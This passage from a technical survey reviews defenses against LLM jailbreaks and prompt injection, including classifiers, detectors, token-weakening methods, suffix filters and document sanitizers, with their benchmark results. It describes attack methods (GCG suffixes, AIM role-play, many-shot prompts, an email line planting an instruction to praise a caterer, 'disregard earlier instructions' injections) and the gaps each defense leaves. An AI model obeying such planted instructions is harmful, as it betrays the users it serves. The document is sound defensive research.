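Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of allowed content, adjusted the thresholds and switched to a smaller model. The improved system, trained on a constitution covering chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the model with it took 23.7% more compute.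 A version with a broader constitution, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden request across harmless-looking text, or to have the model answer in code words that seemed innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers.

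To save computing, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. The cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges on, and the system refuses only after the expensive one has checked them. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads numbers called activations that Claude computes anyway while writing. If $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

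$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. The system averages the scores of neighboring tokens so that one odd token does not stop an answer. For suspicious exchanges, it combines the probe's score with that of the second classifier. The two make fairly different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

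| Anthropic system | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025. But their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two-stage system without a probe refused even less. The new architecture therefore probably accounts for little of the improvement. The reduction in computing is much clearer. If the older design still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the final one would add less than 1%. Attackers also found fewer serious jailbreaks in the final system than in any of the others.

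### Detecting injected instructions

A guard model trained on dangerous requests would let through the caterer's email from the first section, because praising a caterer is harmless. An injection detector has to recognize that a sentence in the email is an instruction to the assistant. The most common kind of detector is a small classifier trained on examples of clean and injected text.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that many of these classifiers react to single words. One, ProtectAIv2, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, apparently because "ignore" is so common in injections. Their test set, NotInject, has 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three such trigger words. ProtectAIv2 passed 57% of them, and Meta's Prompt Guard passed fewer than 1%.

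Li and Liu then trained their own classifier, now known as PIGuard, and looked for its trigger words by feeding it each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token cannot be an injection, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, and Li and Liu added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks detected rose from 76% to 77%. PIGuard still flagged 14% of ordinary harmless texts, which fits the large loss of clean utility that *AutoDojo* measured with the same detector.

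Raising the threshold may not stop a system from refusing harmless inputs. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), trained detectors scored some harmless documents about computer security as near-certain injections, although the documents contained no commands to override anything. A threshold high enough to pass them would probably also let many real attacks through.

Known-answer detection avoids trigger words by testing what a document does to a model:

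1. The detector generates a random secret string.
2. It asks a model to repeat the string and ignore the text that follows, which is the untrusted document.
3. If the reply does not contain the string, the detector concludes that something in the document diverted the model, and flags it.

The method depends on a model that injections can divert but ordinary text cannot. Zhong, Miao and colleagues tested it with five models in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). It missed 99.5% of injections with Llama 3, though it flagged no clean texts. With Falcon, it missed only 4% but flagged 82% of clean texts.

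Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained a model specifically for this test and deliberately made it more vulnerable to injections. Their training alternates between two steps. In the first, they search for injections that would hijack the main application while the detection model still repeats the secret string. In the second, they update the detection model $g$ to minimize

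$$-\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x_c \in X_c} \ell\big(k, g(s \,\Vert\, x_c)\big) + \frac{\beta}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(k, g(s \,\Vert\, x)\big)$$

Here $k$ is the secret string, $s$ is the instruction to repeat it, and $s \,\Vert\, x$ is that instruction followed by the document $x$. The loss $\ell$ is small when the reply is close to $k$. The first term trains the model to omit the string from its reply when a document contains an injection (the set $X_c$), and the second trains it to include the string when a document is clean (the set $X$). $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

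In tests on tasks such as summarizing text and detecting spam, DataSentinel had a false positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of injections from existing attacks. The untrained method had a false positive rate of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of attacks found by automated search. DataSentinel is weaker when the attacker wants the model to do its original task but produce a different result. For example, an attacker may be able to get a post past a spam filter by changing the wording, without adding a new instruction.

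### Why most refusals can hit harmless inputs

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to all harmless inputs, and in most systems these far outnumber attacks. Suppose that a service receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and uses a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. It refuses 90 attacks and 999 harmless inputs, so 92% of its refusals are mistakes. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $t$ the share of attacks caught and $f$ the false positive rate, then

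$$\text{share of refusals that are mistakes} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi t}$$

With this detector, most refusals are mistakes unless more than about 1.1% of inputs are attacks. A false positive rate of 0.05% would cut the mistakes in the example from 999 to about 50, which is 36% of refusals. But if only one input in 100,000 were an attack, the mistakes would make up about 98% of refusals.

The detector in this example is also better than some real ones. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Prompt Guard, which caught 22.8% of injections while flagging about 3% of harmless inputs. When the threshold was raised to cut false positives to 1%, it caught only 12.8%. At that threshold, it would stop 13 of the 100 attacks in the example and refuse 999 harmless inputs.

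Overall accuracy hides this problem, since a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time in the example. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore evaluates detectors on their decisions to allow or block inputs under a limit on false positives. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports how many attacks a detector catches when it flags 1% of harmless inputs. That figure somewhat overstates real performance, because the threshold is set using the same harmless data as the test, while a real developer has to choose it in advance.

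False positives do less harm when a flag only triggers a second check. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic's probe flagged about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges. Refusing all of them would have made Claude far less useful, but the second classifier left only about 50 of those for the system to refuse.

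## How can a defense weaken only the tokens that drive a jailbreak?

Token Highlighter, the soft-removal method from Hu and colleagues, alters only part of a prompt, whereas paraphrasing and smoothing alter the whole prompt and a detector refuses it entirely. The method finds the tokens that most affect whether the model agrees to the request and shrinks their embeddings before the model answers. Ideally, the model then refuses a jailbreak by itself, and an ordinary user notices little difference.

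### Scoring each token

Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to open its answer with agreement. Hu and colleagues therefore measure how close a prompt brings the model to agreeing. They take a fixed sentence $y$, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this.", and compute what they call the affirmation loss:

$$\mathrm{AffirmationLoss}(x_{1:n}) = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ stands for the embeddings of the prompt's $n$ tokens, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model would answer with $y$. The loss is low when the model is likely to agree. The exact wording of $y$ hardly matters. Using "Here is" instead raised the average attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna only from 14.2% to 14.5%.

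Each token then gets an influence score:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P_\theta(y \mid x_{1:n}) \rVert_2$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i}$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the token's embedding. Each slope measures how much the log-probability of agreement changes when that number changes slightly. The double bars denote the list's length as a vector, which is the token's score. If an embedding had only two numbers, with slopes of 3 and −4, the score would be √(9 + 16) = 5. Because the score ignores direction, a token that pushes the model toward refusal can rank as high as one that pushes it toward agreement.

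Token Highlighter selects the most influential share α of the tokens and multiplies their embeddings by β. Suppose the pupil's role-play request for an essay is 40 tokens long. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.3, the embeddings of the ten most influential tokens shrink to 30% of their size, and the other 30 stay the same. Finding the ten takes one extra forward pass through the model and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

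The method weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, without checking whether the prompt is an attack. A harmless 40-token question about making apple juice therefore has ten tokens weakened. In the harmless prompts that Hu and colleagues inspected, the weakened tokens were mostly question words, "Please" and punctuation marks. In their GCG examples, all the weakened tokens were in the gibberish suffix. In role-play jailbreaks, the weakened tokens included the opening that gives the model a character and the instruction to begin by agreeing.

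### What a shrunken embedding does

It might seem that a token at 30% of its size has 30% of its usual effect, but the models in these tests normalize their inputs. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts out as the embedding, and each layer adds an update to it. Before a layer reads the list, the model rescales it to a standard size:

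$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the list, $g$ is a set of learned weights, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying $x$ by β scales the top and bottom of the fraction by nearly the same amount, so norm(βx) ≈ norm(x). The first step of the first layer therefore receives almost the same input as before.

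The difference appears when the model adds that step's update $u$ to the residual stream, which now contains $\beta x + u$ instead of $x + u$. If the embedding was twice as long as the update before scaling, it is 0.6 times as long at β = 0.3. Later layers then receive less of the token's own meaning and more information from the surrounding text.

Setting β to 0 differs slightly from deleting a token, because a token with an embedding of zero still occupies a position in the prompt, and the model can still write information from other tokens into that position.

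### Results on two models from 2023

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which are both small by current standards and derive from the same base model, Llama 2 7B. They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench for the attacks and a guard model, Llama Guard 2, to judge the answers. To measure how much the method harmed ordinary use, they ran all 805 AlpacaEval instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

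The six attacks were GCG, PAIR and four others. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several rewordings at once. AutoDAN searches automatically for readable jailbreaks, AIM is a fixed role-play template, and many-shot prompts contain invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The table gives the results on Vicuna, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.3. The "random tokens" column is for a version of the defense that weakened tokens chosen at random. Gradient Cuff is an earlier detector by the same researchers, which queries the model many times to decide whether to refuse a prompt.

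| Vicuna-7B | No defense | Token Highlighter | Random tokens | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG ASR | 87% | 14% | 49% | 19% |
| AutoDAN ASR | 89% | 1% | 72% | 50% |
| PAIR ASR | 48% | 27% | 50% | 26% |
| TAP ASR | 63% | 38% | 55% | 39% |
| Many-shot ASR | 66% | 0% | 29% | 28% |
| AIM ASR | 85% | 5% | 75% | 83% |
| Average ASR | 73.0% | 14.2% | 55.0% | 40.8% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 77.2% | 69.8% | 74.3% | 73.8% |

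Hu and colleagues give Gradient Cuff's average attack success rate (ASR) as 24.3% in their main text, but the results for the six attacks average 40.8%. Token Highlighter's ASR is lower than both figures, though Gradient Cuff preserves more of the model's usefulness. Semantic Smoothing's ASR was slightly lower than Token Highlighter's, at 13.2%, but its win rate was only 30.1%.

Token Highlighter stopped nearly all AutoDAN and AIM attacks, while a perplexity filter stopped none of them in the same test. Token Highlighter was much less effective against PAIR and TAP, possibly because their rewordings spread the persuasion over the whole prompt, leaving no small group of tokens to weaken. The 0% attack success rate for many-shot prompts may be partly due to the GCG strings that Hu and colleagues had added to make those prompts stronger.

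The choice of tokens matters on Vicuna. Weakening the influential tokens brought the average ASR to 14.2%, while weakening the same number of random tokens left it at 55.0%. But weakening the influential tokens also did more harm to answers to ordinary questions. It lowered the win rate by 7.4 points, compared with 2.9 for random tokens.

On Llama 2, which already refuses most attacks, slightly weakening random tokens worked almost as well as using gradient scores to choose them. Without a defense, 11.5% of attacks succeeded. Token Highlighter, with a milder β of 0.5, reduced this to 1.8%, and weakening random tokens reduced it to 3.0%, a difference of 7 successful attacks out of 600. The win rate fell from 76.3% to 74.7% with Token Highlighter and rose to 77.5% with random tokens.

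### How much to shrink

A smaller β or a larger α stops more attacks but damages more harmless prompts. Hu and colleagues tested nine combinations of the two values on Vicuna. Each cell below gives the average ASR, followed by the AlpacaEval win rate.

| Share of tokens weakened (α) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59.7% / 77.2% | 46.3% / 75.1% | 14.2% / 69.8% |
| 50% | 54.5% / 75.7% | 33.5% / 73.3% | 8.0% / 58.8% |
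| 75% | 50.7% / 75.6% | 21.0% / 69.1% | 9.7% / 46.4% |

Weakening a few tokens strongly works better than weakening many tokens mildly. Shrinking 25% of tokens to 0.3 gives almost the same win rate as shrinking 75% to 0.4, but a lower attack success rate (14% versus 21%).

The results also change abruptly with β. At α = 0.25, AIM succeeded 85% of the time when β was 0.4 but only 5% when it was 0.3. A developer therefore has to tune β for each model. A β of 0.5 worked for Llama 2 but would have left Vicuna with an ASR of about 60%.

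Token Highlighter can also work alongside other defenses. Self Reminder, which adds an instruction to answer responsibly, alone had an average attack success rate of 42.7% on Vicuna. Adding Token Highlighter at β = 0.3 reduced this to 2.3% but also lowered the win rate from 68.4% to 53.6%.

Hu and colleagues also let GCG and TAP optimize their prompts against the defended model. On Vicuna, the ASR rose by about 10 percentage points for GCG and 4 for TAP; on Llama 2, it rose by 2 points for GCG and 1 for TAP. GCG's increase on Vicuna, from 14% to about 24%, is substantial, although they call all these increases minor. They adapted only two of the six attacks, so this is limited evidence about how the defense would perform against a determined attacker.

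### Tests on newer models

In a follow-up, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for an explanation of why weakening tokens helps. A language model gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much information it takes from that token. They added up the weights on the harmful request as the model was about to write the first token of its answer, and compared the total with and without the jailbreak:

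$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request inside the jailbreak}}{\text{attention to the request alone}}$$

As GCG optimized its suffix against Gemma-2-9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. The request was still in the prompt, but the model drew much less information from it. The rate also fell with AutoDAN and many-shot prompts.

They then tested β = 1 (no change), 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 against GCG on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. As β fell, the ASR fell and attention to the harmful request recovered. This fits the idea that weakening the suffix lowers the ASR by restoring attention to the request, but it does not establish the cause, because shrinking the embeddings could change both without one causing the other.

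A second test also measured usefulness, with β = 0.5 on all four models. Every jailbreak in it had succeeded against the undefended model, so the starting ASR was 100%. Token Highlighter lowered it to 76% on Mistral, 64% on Qwen2.5, 28% on Llama-3.1 and 25% on Gemma-2, an average of 48%. The average win rate, which measured usefulness, fell only from 83.2% to 82.9%. Hu and colleagues had picked β to match the ASR of another defense, so a smaller value would probably have stopped more attacks but reduced usefulness more.

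That other defense, Attention Sharpening, does not need to locate any tokens. It divides the model's attention scores for the prompt by a number below 1 before turning them into weights, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens. The model may then refuse if the attention lands on the harmful request, or miss the harmful point in its answer if the attention lands on the surrounding text. Its results were similar to Token Highlighter's, with an average ASR of 51% and a win rate of 80.7%.

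Attention Sharpening adds no computation, whereas Token Highlighter needs gradients. Hu and colleagues estimate that computing gradients roughly doubles the memory required, but their estimate includes gradients for all the model's weights, and Token Highlighter uses only the gradients for the embeddings. Like RESTA, both defenses need access to the model's internals.

In an independent test, Token Highlighter was less effective on a larger model. *Dagger Behind Smile* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested it against a fluent jailbreak and found that it reduced the ASR from 95% to 46% on Llama-3.1-8B but only from 68% to 63% on Llama-3.3-70B. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

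### Weakening only when a signal calls for it

A defense could avoid altering every prompt equally by adjusting its strength to signs of trouble. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, do this while the model is writing its answer. They track how widely the model spreads its attention and compare this with its attention while it was reading the prompt. If the attention becomes unusually diffuse, a control signal $C_t$ between 0 and 1 rises. TERM then multiplies one layer's update to the residual stream, for the most recent tokens, by

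$$\omega_t = \mathrm{clip}(1 - kC_t,\, -1,\, 1)$$

where $k$ sets the sensitivity and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. With $k = 9$, a signal of 0.05 weakens the update to 55% of its size. A signal of 0.2 gives −0.8, which reverses the update's direction.

On Llama-3.1-8B, TERM raised the average share of jailbreaks blocked across seven attacks from 38.1% to 97.0%. It also lowered the refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking questions from 5.6% to 1.4%. When Dang and colleagues let TERM weaken updates but not reverse them, it blocked only 41.7% of attacks, barely more than the undefended model. This is a reason to doubt that weakening alone will be enough on newer models, though it doesn't test soft removal directly, because TERM acts on a layer's updates instead of on selected prompt tokens.

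TERM needs the comparison with the prompt to avoid refusing too many harmless questions. Without it, TERM still blocked 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of the harmless questions. On Qwen3-14B, the full version blocked 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously succeeded, but let through 8.6% that the model had previously blocked. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### Deleting a suspected suffix

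Hard removal is simpler when the attack forms a separate block of text. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, built a filter that deletes GCG-style suffixes before the prompt reaches the model:

1. A segmentation model splits the prompt into sentence-like pieces.
2. A small classifier labels each piece as ordinary text or part of a suffix.
3. Simple rules correct likely mistakes. For example, the filter keeps a single flagged piece that has ordinary text on both sides, because a real suffix rarely appears there.
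4. The filter deletes the pieces that are still flagged and passes the rest to the model.

The classifier was trained on about 419,000 machine-generated suffixes and 52,000 ordinary instructions. Each harmful request was tested with 20 different suffixes, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked. On Llama-2-7B, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 81.1% to 1.8%, and from 93.1% to 4.0% with a stronger suffix generator. On GPT-4, the filter reduced it from 18.4% to 3.9%.

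GPT-3.5 was harder to protect, and its attack success rate fell from 92.1% to 16.9%. The filter removed the whole suffix in only 76.4% of cases, and in one failure, two ordinary-looking words left from the suffix were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. The filter deleted the entire prompt in another 2.9% of cases. Khachaturov and Mullins left Vicuna out of the tests because it already complied with 53.5% of the harmful requests without any suffix.

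Unlike Token Highlighter, the filter leaves a prompt unchanged if the classifier flags nothing, so it affects ordinary users only when the classifier flags part of a harmless prompt by mistake. Scores on mathematics problems and a test of truthfulness changed by at most 1.5%. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, scores fell by 3.9% for Mistral-7B and 5.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Khachaturov and Mullins consider most of these changes within the noise, but both models lost accuracy on all three multiple-choice tests.

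These results complicate the case for soft removal. Hu and colleagues chose to shrink tokens rather than delete them to protect ordinary queries, but the lowest β in their published tests is 0.125, from the follow-up, so those tests don't show what would happen if Token Highlighter deleted the tokens it selects. Deleting a quarter of every prompt would probably do serious damage, but deleting only flagged text does much less.

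The suffix filter also works in front of a model that the developer cannot inspect, and its two small models need only 1.7 GB of graphics memory. But it detects text that resembles a machine-generated suffix, so it may miss a handwritten role-play jailbreak like AIM, whose success rate on Vicuna Token Highlighter cut from 85% to 5%.

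## How can injected instructions be cut out of documents and tool results?

A suffix filter works because machine-generated gibberish doesn't look like ordinary text. An injected instruction is usually a plain sentence, so a sanitizer must distinguish it from the surrounding text in some other way.

Suppose the caterer's email from the first section has four sentences. The first gives the delivery time, the second describes the menu, the third asks the user to confirm the number of guests by Wednesday, and the fourth tells any AI assistant to praise the caterer. The user wants a summary and a to-do list, so an ideal sanitizer would delete only the fourth sentence. The outcomes below for this email are inferred from how each method works, not from tests.

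### Obeying the document to find the instruction

PISanitizer, the method of Geng and colleagues, uses a helper model, Llama-3.1-8B, that deliberately obeys the document:

1. PISanitizer instructs the helper to do whatever the document says.
2. The helper generates a single token, the first of its answer.
3. PISanitizer reads how much attention the helper paid to each token of the document while generating that answer token.
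4. It smooths these scores, finds the peaks and merges peaks that are fewer than ten tokens apart into groups.
5. If the highest score in the strongest group exceeds a threshold, it deletes the whole group.
6. It repeats the process until it finds nothing to delete, up to five times.

A model computes attention many times over, in several "heads" within each layer. If $a_k^{lh}$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $l$ pays to token $k$, and each layer has $H$ heads, the token's score is

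$$s_k = \max_{l} \; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{lh}$$

Taking the maximum over layers preserves the signal from the few layers that react strongly to instructions. The threshold for deletion is 0.01. If the helper spread its attention evenly over a 5,000-token document, each token would score at most 0.0002, so a token needs at least 50 times an even share of attention to trigger a deletion.

The helper does not receive the user's request. When Geng and colleagues gave it the user's question instead of the order to obey, it attended to the passages containing the answer, and PISanitizer deleted some of them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, the score on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

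The main tests used six tasks from LongBench, a benchmark with inputs of about 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B as the main model, 27% to 100% of injections succeeded without a defense, depending on the task and attack, while at most 4% succeeded with PISanitizer. Scores on clean documents stayed the same, and PISanitizer deleted less than one token from each on average. In attacked documents, it removed about 90% of the injected tokens, and about 80% of what it removed was injected text.

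PISanitizer needs access to the helper model's attention but not to the main model, so it can protect closed models. Without it, GPT-5 resisted most injections in question answering and summarization, but 68% of injections succeeded in code completion. PISanitizer reduced that rate to zero. Cleaning a document took about 1.8 seconds on an H100 data-center GPU.

LongBench documents rarely contain instructions the user needs, but an agent's tool results often do. On AgentDojo, PISanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 3%, but also reduced clean utility from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues examined 13 tasks PISanitizer had harmed and found that 11 depended on a legitimate instruction, such as a request to pay a bill by bank transfer.

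PISanitizer could damage the caterer's email in the same way. The first round would probably delete the line about praising the caterer. The request for guest numbers would then be the strongest remaining instruction, and the second round might delete it.

### Why a more compelling injection is easier to find

Geng and colleagues argue that PISanitizer puts attackers in a dilemma. The more strongly an injection compels a model to follow it, the more attention it receives from the helper, and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it. Their results fit this argument, since the attack that succeeded most often was the plainest, an instruction with no persuasive wording. But even that attack succeeded in at most four of 100 cases per task, so the evidence is weak.

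The argument holds only if the attack uses an explicit instruction and the model pays close attention to the instructions it follows. An attacker can plant a false statement instead of an instruction. If a web page claims that a malicious software package is the best available, a model may recommend it, although the page contains no instruction to delete. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that PISanitizer cannot stop this kind of attack.

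Besides instructions, an injection may contain its own data, such as a passage for the model to classify. In a test of such attacks, PISanitizer removed the instructions and cut the attack success rate from 75% to zero, but left some of the planted data in place. The score on the user's task rose from 0.12 to 0.67, compared with 0.76 without an attack.

The dilemma also depends on the helper and the main model reacting the same way. The main model is working on the user's request, while the helper is following the instructions in the document, so an attacker might find wording that affects only the main model. Geng and colleagues tried to construct such attacks but had little success.

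### Training a detector on attention

Zhong and colleagues also use attention, but they train a classifier to interpret it. Their system, Rennervate, records the attention that each document token receives from the first 32 tokens of the main model's own answer to the user's request. A network with fewer than a million parameters learns which answer tokens and attention heads are informative, then scores each document token as injected or clean. Rennervate averages the scores over five neighboring tokens to smooth out isolated errors and deletes the tokens that it still classifies as injected.

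On five models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, 61% to 86% of attacks succeeded without a defense, and at most 0.2% succeeded with Rennervate. A judge model preferred answers based on sanitized text over answers based on the original clean text 44% to 47% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

Rennervate did worse on tasks that were not in its training data. In one combination of tasks on Llama 3, 24% of attacks still succeeded. When the user's task was to correct grammar, the judge preferred the sanitized version only 2% to 17% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found that Rennervate sometimes left planted data behind, and that a single misclassified token can spoil a grammar correction.

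Rennervate reads the main model's attention, so a customer who can reach a model only through a text interface cannot apply it directly. Zhong and colleagues suggest running it on a small local model first and sending the cleaned text to the main one. An RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, is enough for this.

### Asking a language model to quote the injection

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model as a guardrail, prompting it to check each tool result for an injection. If the guardrail model finds one, it quotes the injected passage, and a simple program deletes it.

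The quotation may differ from the original by a space or a comma, so the program uses fuzzy matching. It looks for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them.

In the caterer's email, a capable guardrail model would probably quote only the planted fourth sentence, because it addresses AI assistants and is unrelated to the user's request. But if the third and fourth sentences both begin with "Please", fuzzy matching could start at the first "Please" and delete everything through the end of the fourth sentence, including the request for guest numbers. Allowing only spaces and punctuation between the matched words would prevent this.

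Shi and colleagues tested four guardrail models on AgentDojo, with an agent based on GPT-4.1. For the attack success rate (ASR) in the table, an attacker's goal counts as met if any of four attacks achieves it. The other figures are averages over the four attacks.

| Guardrail model | False positives | Injections missed | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
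| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

GPT-4.1 could detect these injections when used as a guardrail, even though it was vulnerable to them when used as an agent. Shi and colleagues found little sign that it had memorized the benchmark.

PromptArmor needs a capable guardrail model. GPT-3.5 did not recognize the term "prompt injection" and at first missed 60% of attacks. Adding a definition reduced this to 16% but raised false positives from 0.06% to 11%. Among the open Qwen3 models, the 8-billion-parameter version missed 27% of injections, or 16% when it reasoned before answering, while the 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors. PromptArmor needs no access to any model's internals, but it has to call the guardrail model for every tool result.

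Shi and colleagues measured utility only under attack. Wang and colleagues rebuilt PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 as the guardrail and found that it reduced a GPT-4o agent's utility without attacks from 81.4% to 72.2%, because it sometimes deleted harmless content. That loss is larger than one would expect from a false positive rate of 0.56%. The difference may come from the prompt, which Wang and colleagues had to reword because the original sometimes made the guardrail add commentary that interfered with the matching.

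### Training a model to copy everything else

DataFilter, by Wang and colleagues, reads the user's request and the document, then writes out the document without the injection. It is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with additional training. If $u$ is the user's request, $x$ the document and $x_{\text{clean}}$ the document without the injection, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_{\text{clean}} \mid u, x)$$

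The loss is low when the model gives the correct copy a high probability. Wang and colleagues began with 19,000 requests, each with a text to work on. They included each text once without an injection, to teach the model to copy clean documents exactly, and three times with an instruction planted in it. The planted instructions came from other examples in the same collection, so most were ordinary requests that weren't obviously malicious.

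Early versions of the model tended to keep writing after removing an injection, inventing an ending for the document. To teach the model to stop where the original stopped, Wang and colleagues cut some of the training texts short. They also varied the position of the injection, since an attacker can place it anywhere.

Tool results often arrive as JSON, a format that organizes data into labeled fields. A missing bracket or quotation mark can make the whole result unreadable to a program. DataFilter therefore cleans each label and value separately, then rebuilds the structure.

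A version of DataFilter trained without the user's request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting everything that looked like an instruction. The full version should keep the Wednesday deadline in the caterer's email, because the user asked for a list of things to do. If the user had asked only when lunch would arrive, DataFilter might delete the deadline, but that would not affect the answer.

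In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, DataFilter reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 42.5% to zero, and none of the four attacks succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. Utility without an attack fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%, while utility under the strongest attack rose from 45.8% to 72.4%. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in simulated tool results, the success rate of plain injections fell from 34.4% to 2.0%.

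DataFilter can run in front of any model. Wang and colleagues estimated from published server speeds and prices that it adds about half a second to a typical GPT-4o task in AgentDojo and raises its cost by about 1%. It has to run again whenever new data arrives. It also performs poorly if the user's request is buried in a long prompt with tool descriptions and policies, so developers have to extract the request themselves in those cases. Wang and colleagues also report that attacks optimized against DataFilter succeeded 83% of the time.

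### Comparing each sentence with the user's request

A language model that cleans a document can follow the instructions injected into it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* reports that a model asked to paraphrase texts containing injected instructions carried them out in 82.7% of cases. The paper's sanitizer, SONAR, avoids this by using a model that outputs only probabilities. Given two sentences, this model estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, a task known as natural language inference. The model has 184 million parameters, which makes it much smaller than DataFilter.

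For each sentence $S_i$ in the document, SONAR computes two scores relative to the user's instruction $I$:

$$a_i = p_{\text{implies}}(I, S_i) - p_{\text{contradicts}}(I, S_i), \qquad c_i = p_{\text{contradicts}}(S_i, I)$$

Ordinary facts neither follow from a request for a summary nor contradict it, so both scores should be near zero. An instruction to do something else should have a low $a_i$ and a high $c_i$. SONAR then measures how unusual each sentence is within its own document:

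$$q_i = z(c_i) + z(-a_i)$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the document's average. A sentence becomes a "seed" if its $q_i$ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average $q$.

Suppose the four sentences of the caterer's email have $a$ scores of 0.02, 0, −0.05 and −0.50, and $c$ scores of 0.03, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.48. Their $q$ scores are then about −1.3, −1.2, −0.9 and 3.4. The threshold is 3.0, so only the planted sentence, at 3.4, becomes a seed.

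But SONAR also treats a sentence as a seed if the model gives it at least a 50% probability of being a command. The request for guest numbers would probably meet that condition. SONAR deletes everything from the first seed to the last, so it would also delete a harmless sentence between them.

SONAR next extends the deletion to neighboring sentences, since an injection may dismiss the user's task in one sentence and give the attacker's task in another. It adds adjacent sentences with unusually low $a$ scores, then sentences one or two steps away that have strong links in meaning to a seed. On attacks that told the model to disregard earlier instructions, deleting only the seeds left an ASR of 25.5%, compared with 1.4% for the full method.

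The first tests used 208 texts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of ordinary instructions, with an injection that told the model to print a particular word. Across five main models, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 33% and 98% without a defense and at most 2.4% with SONAR. On BIPIA, a benchmark with more varied tasks, SONAR reduced the ASR from 32.5% to 2% for emails and from 83% to 15% for code.

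SONAR works with any main model and took between 0.04 and 0.33 seconds per text on one GPU. It handles code less well because code does not divide into sentences, and it sometimes leaves behind parts of an injection that make the model act as if it had already finished the task.

SONAR also deletes text from clean documents by design. If no sentence qualifies as a seed, it selects the most suspicious one anyway, in case it missed an attack. The only exception is that it never deletes the entire text. On clean AlpacaFarm texts, these deletions lowered the score for completing the user's task by about four points.

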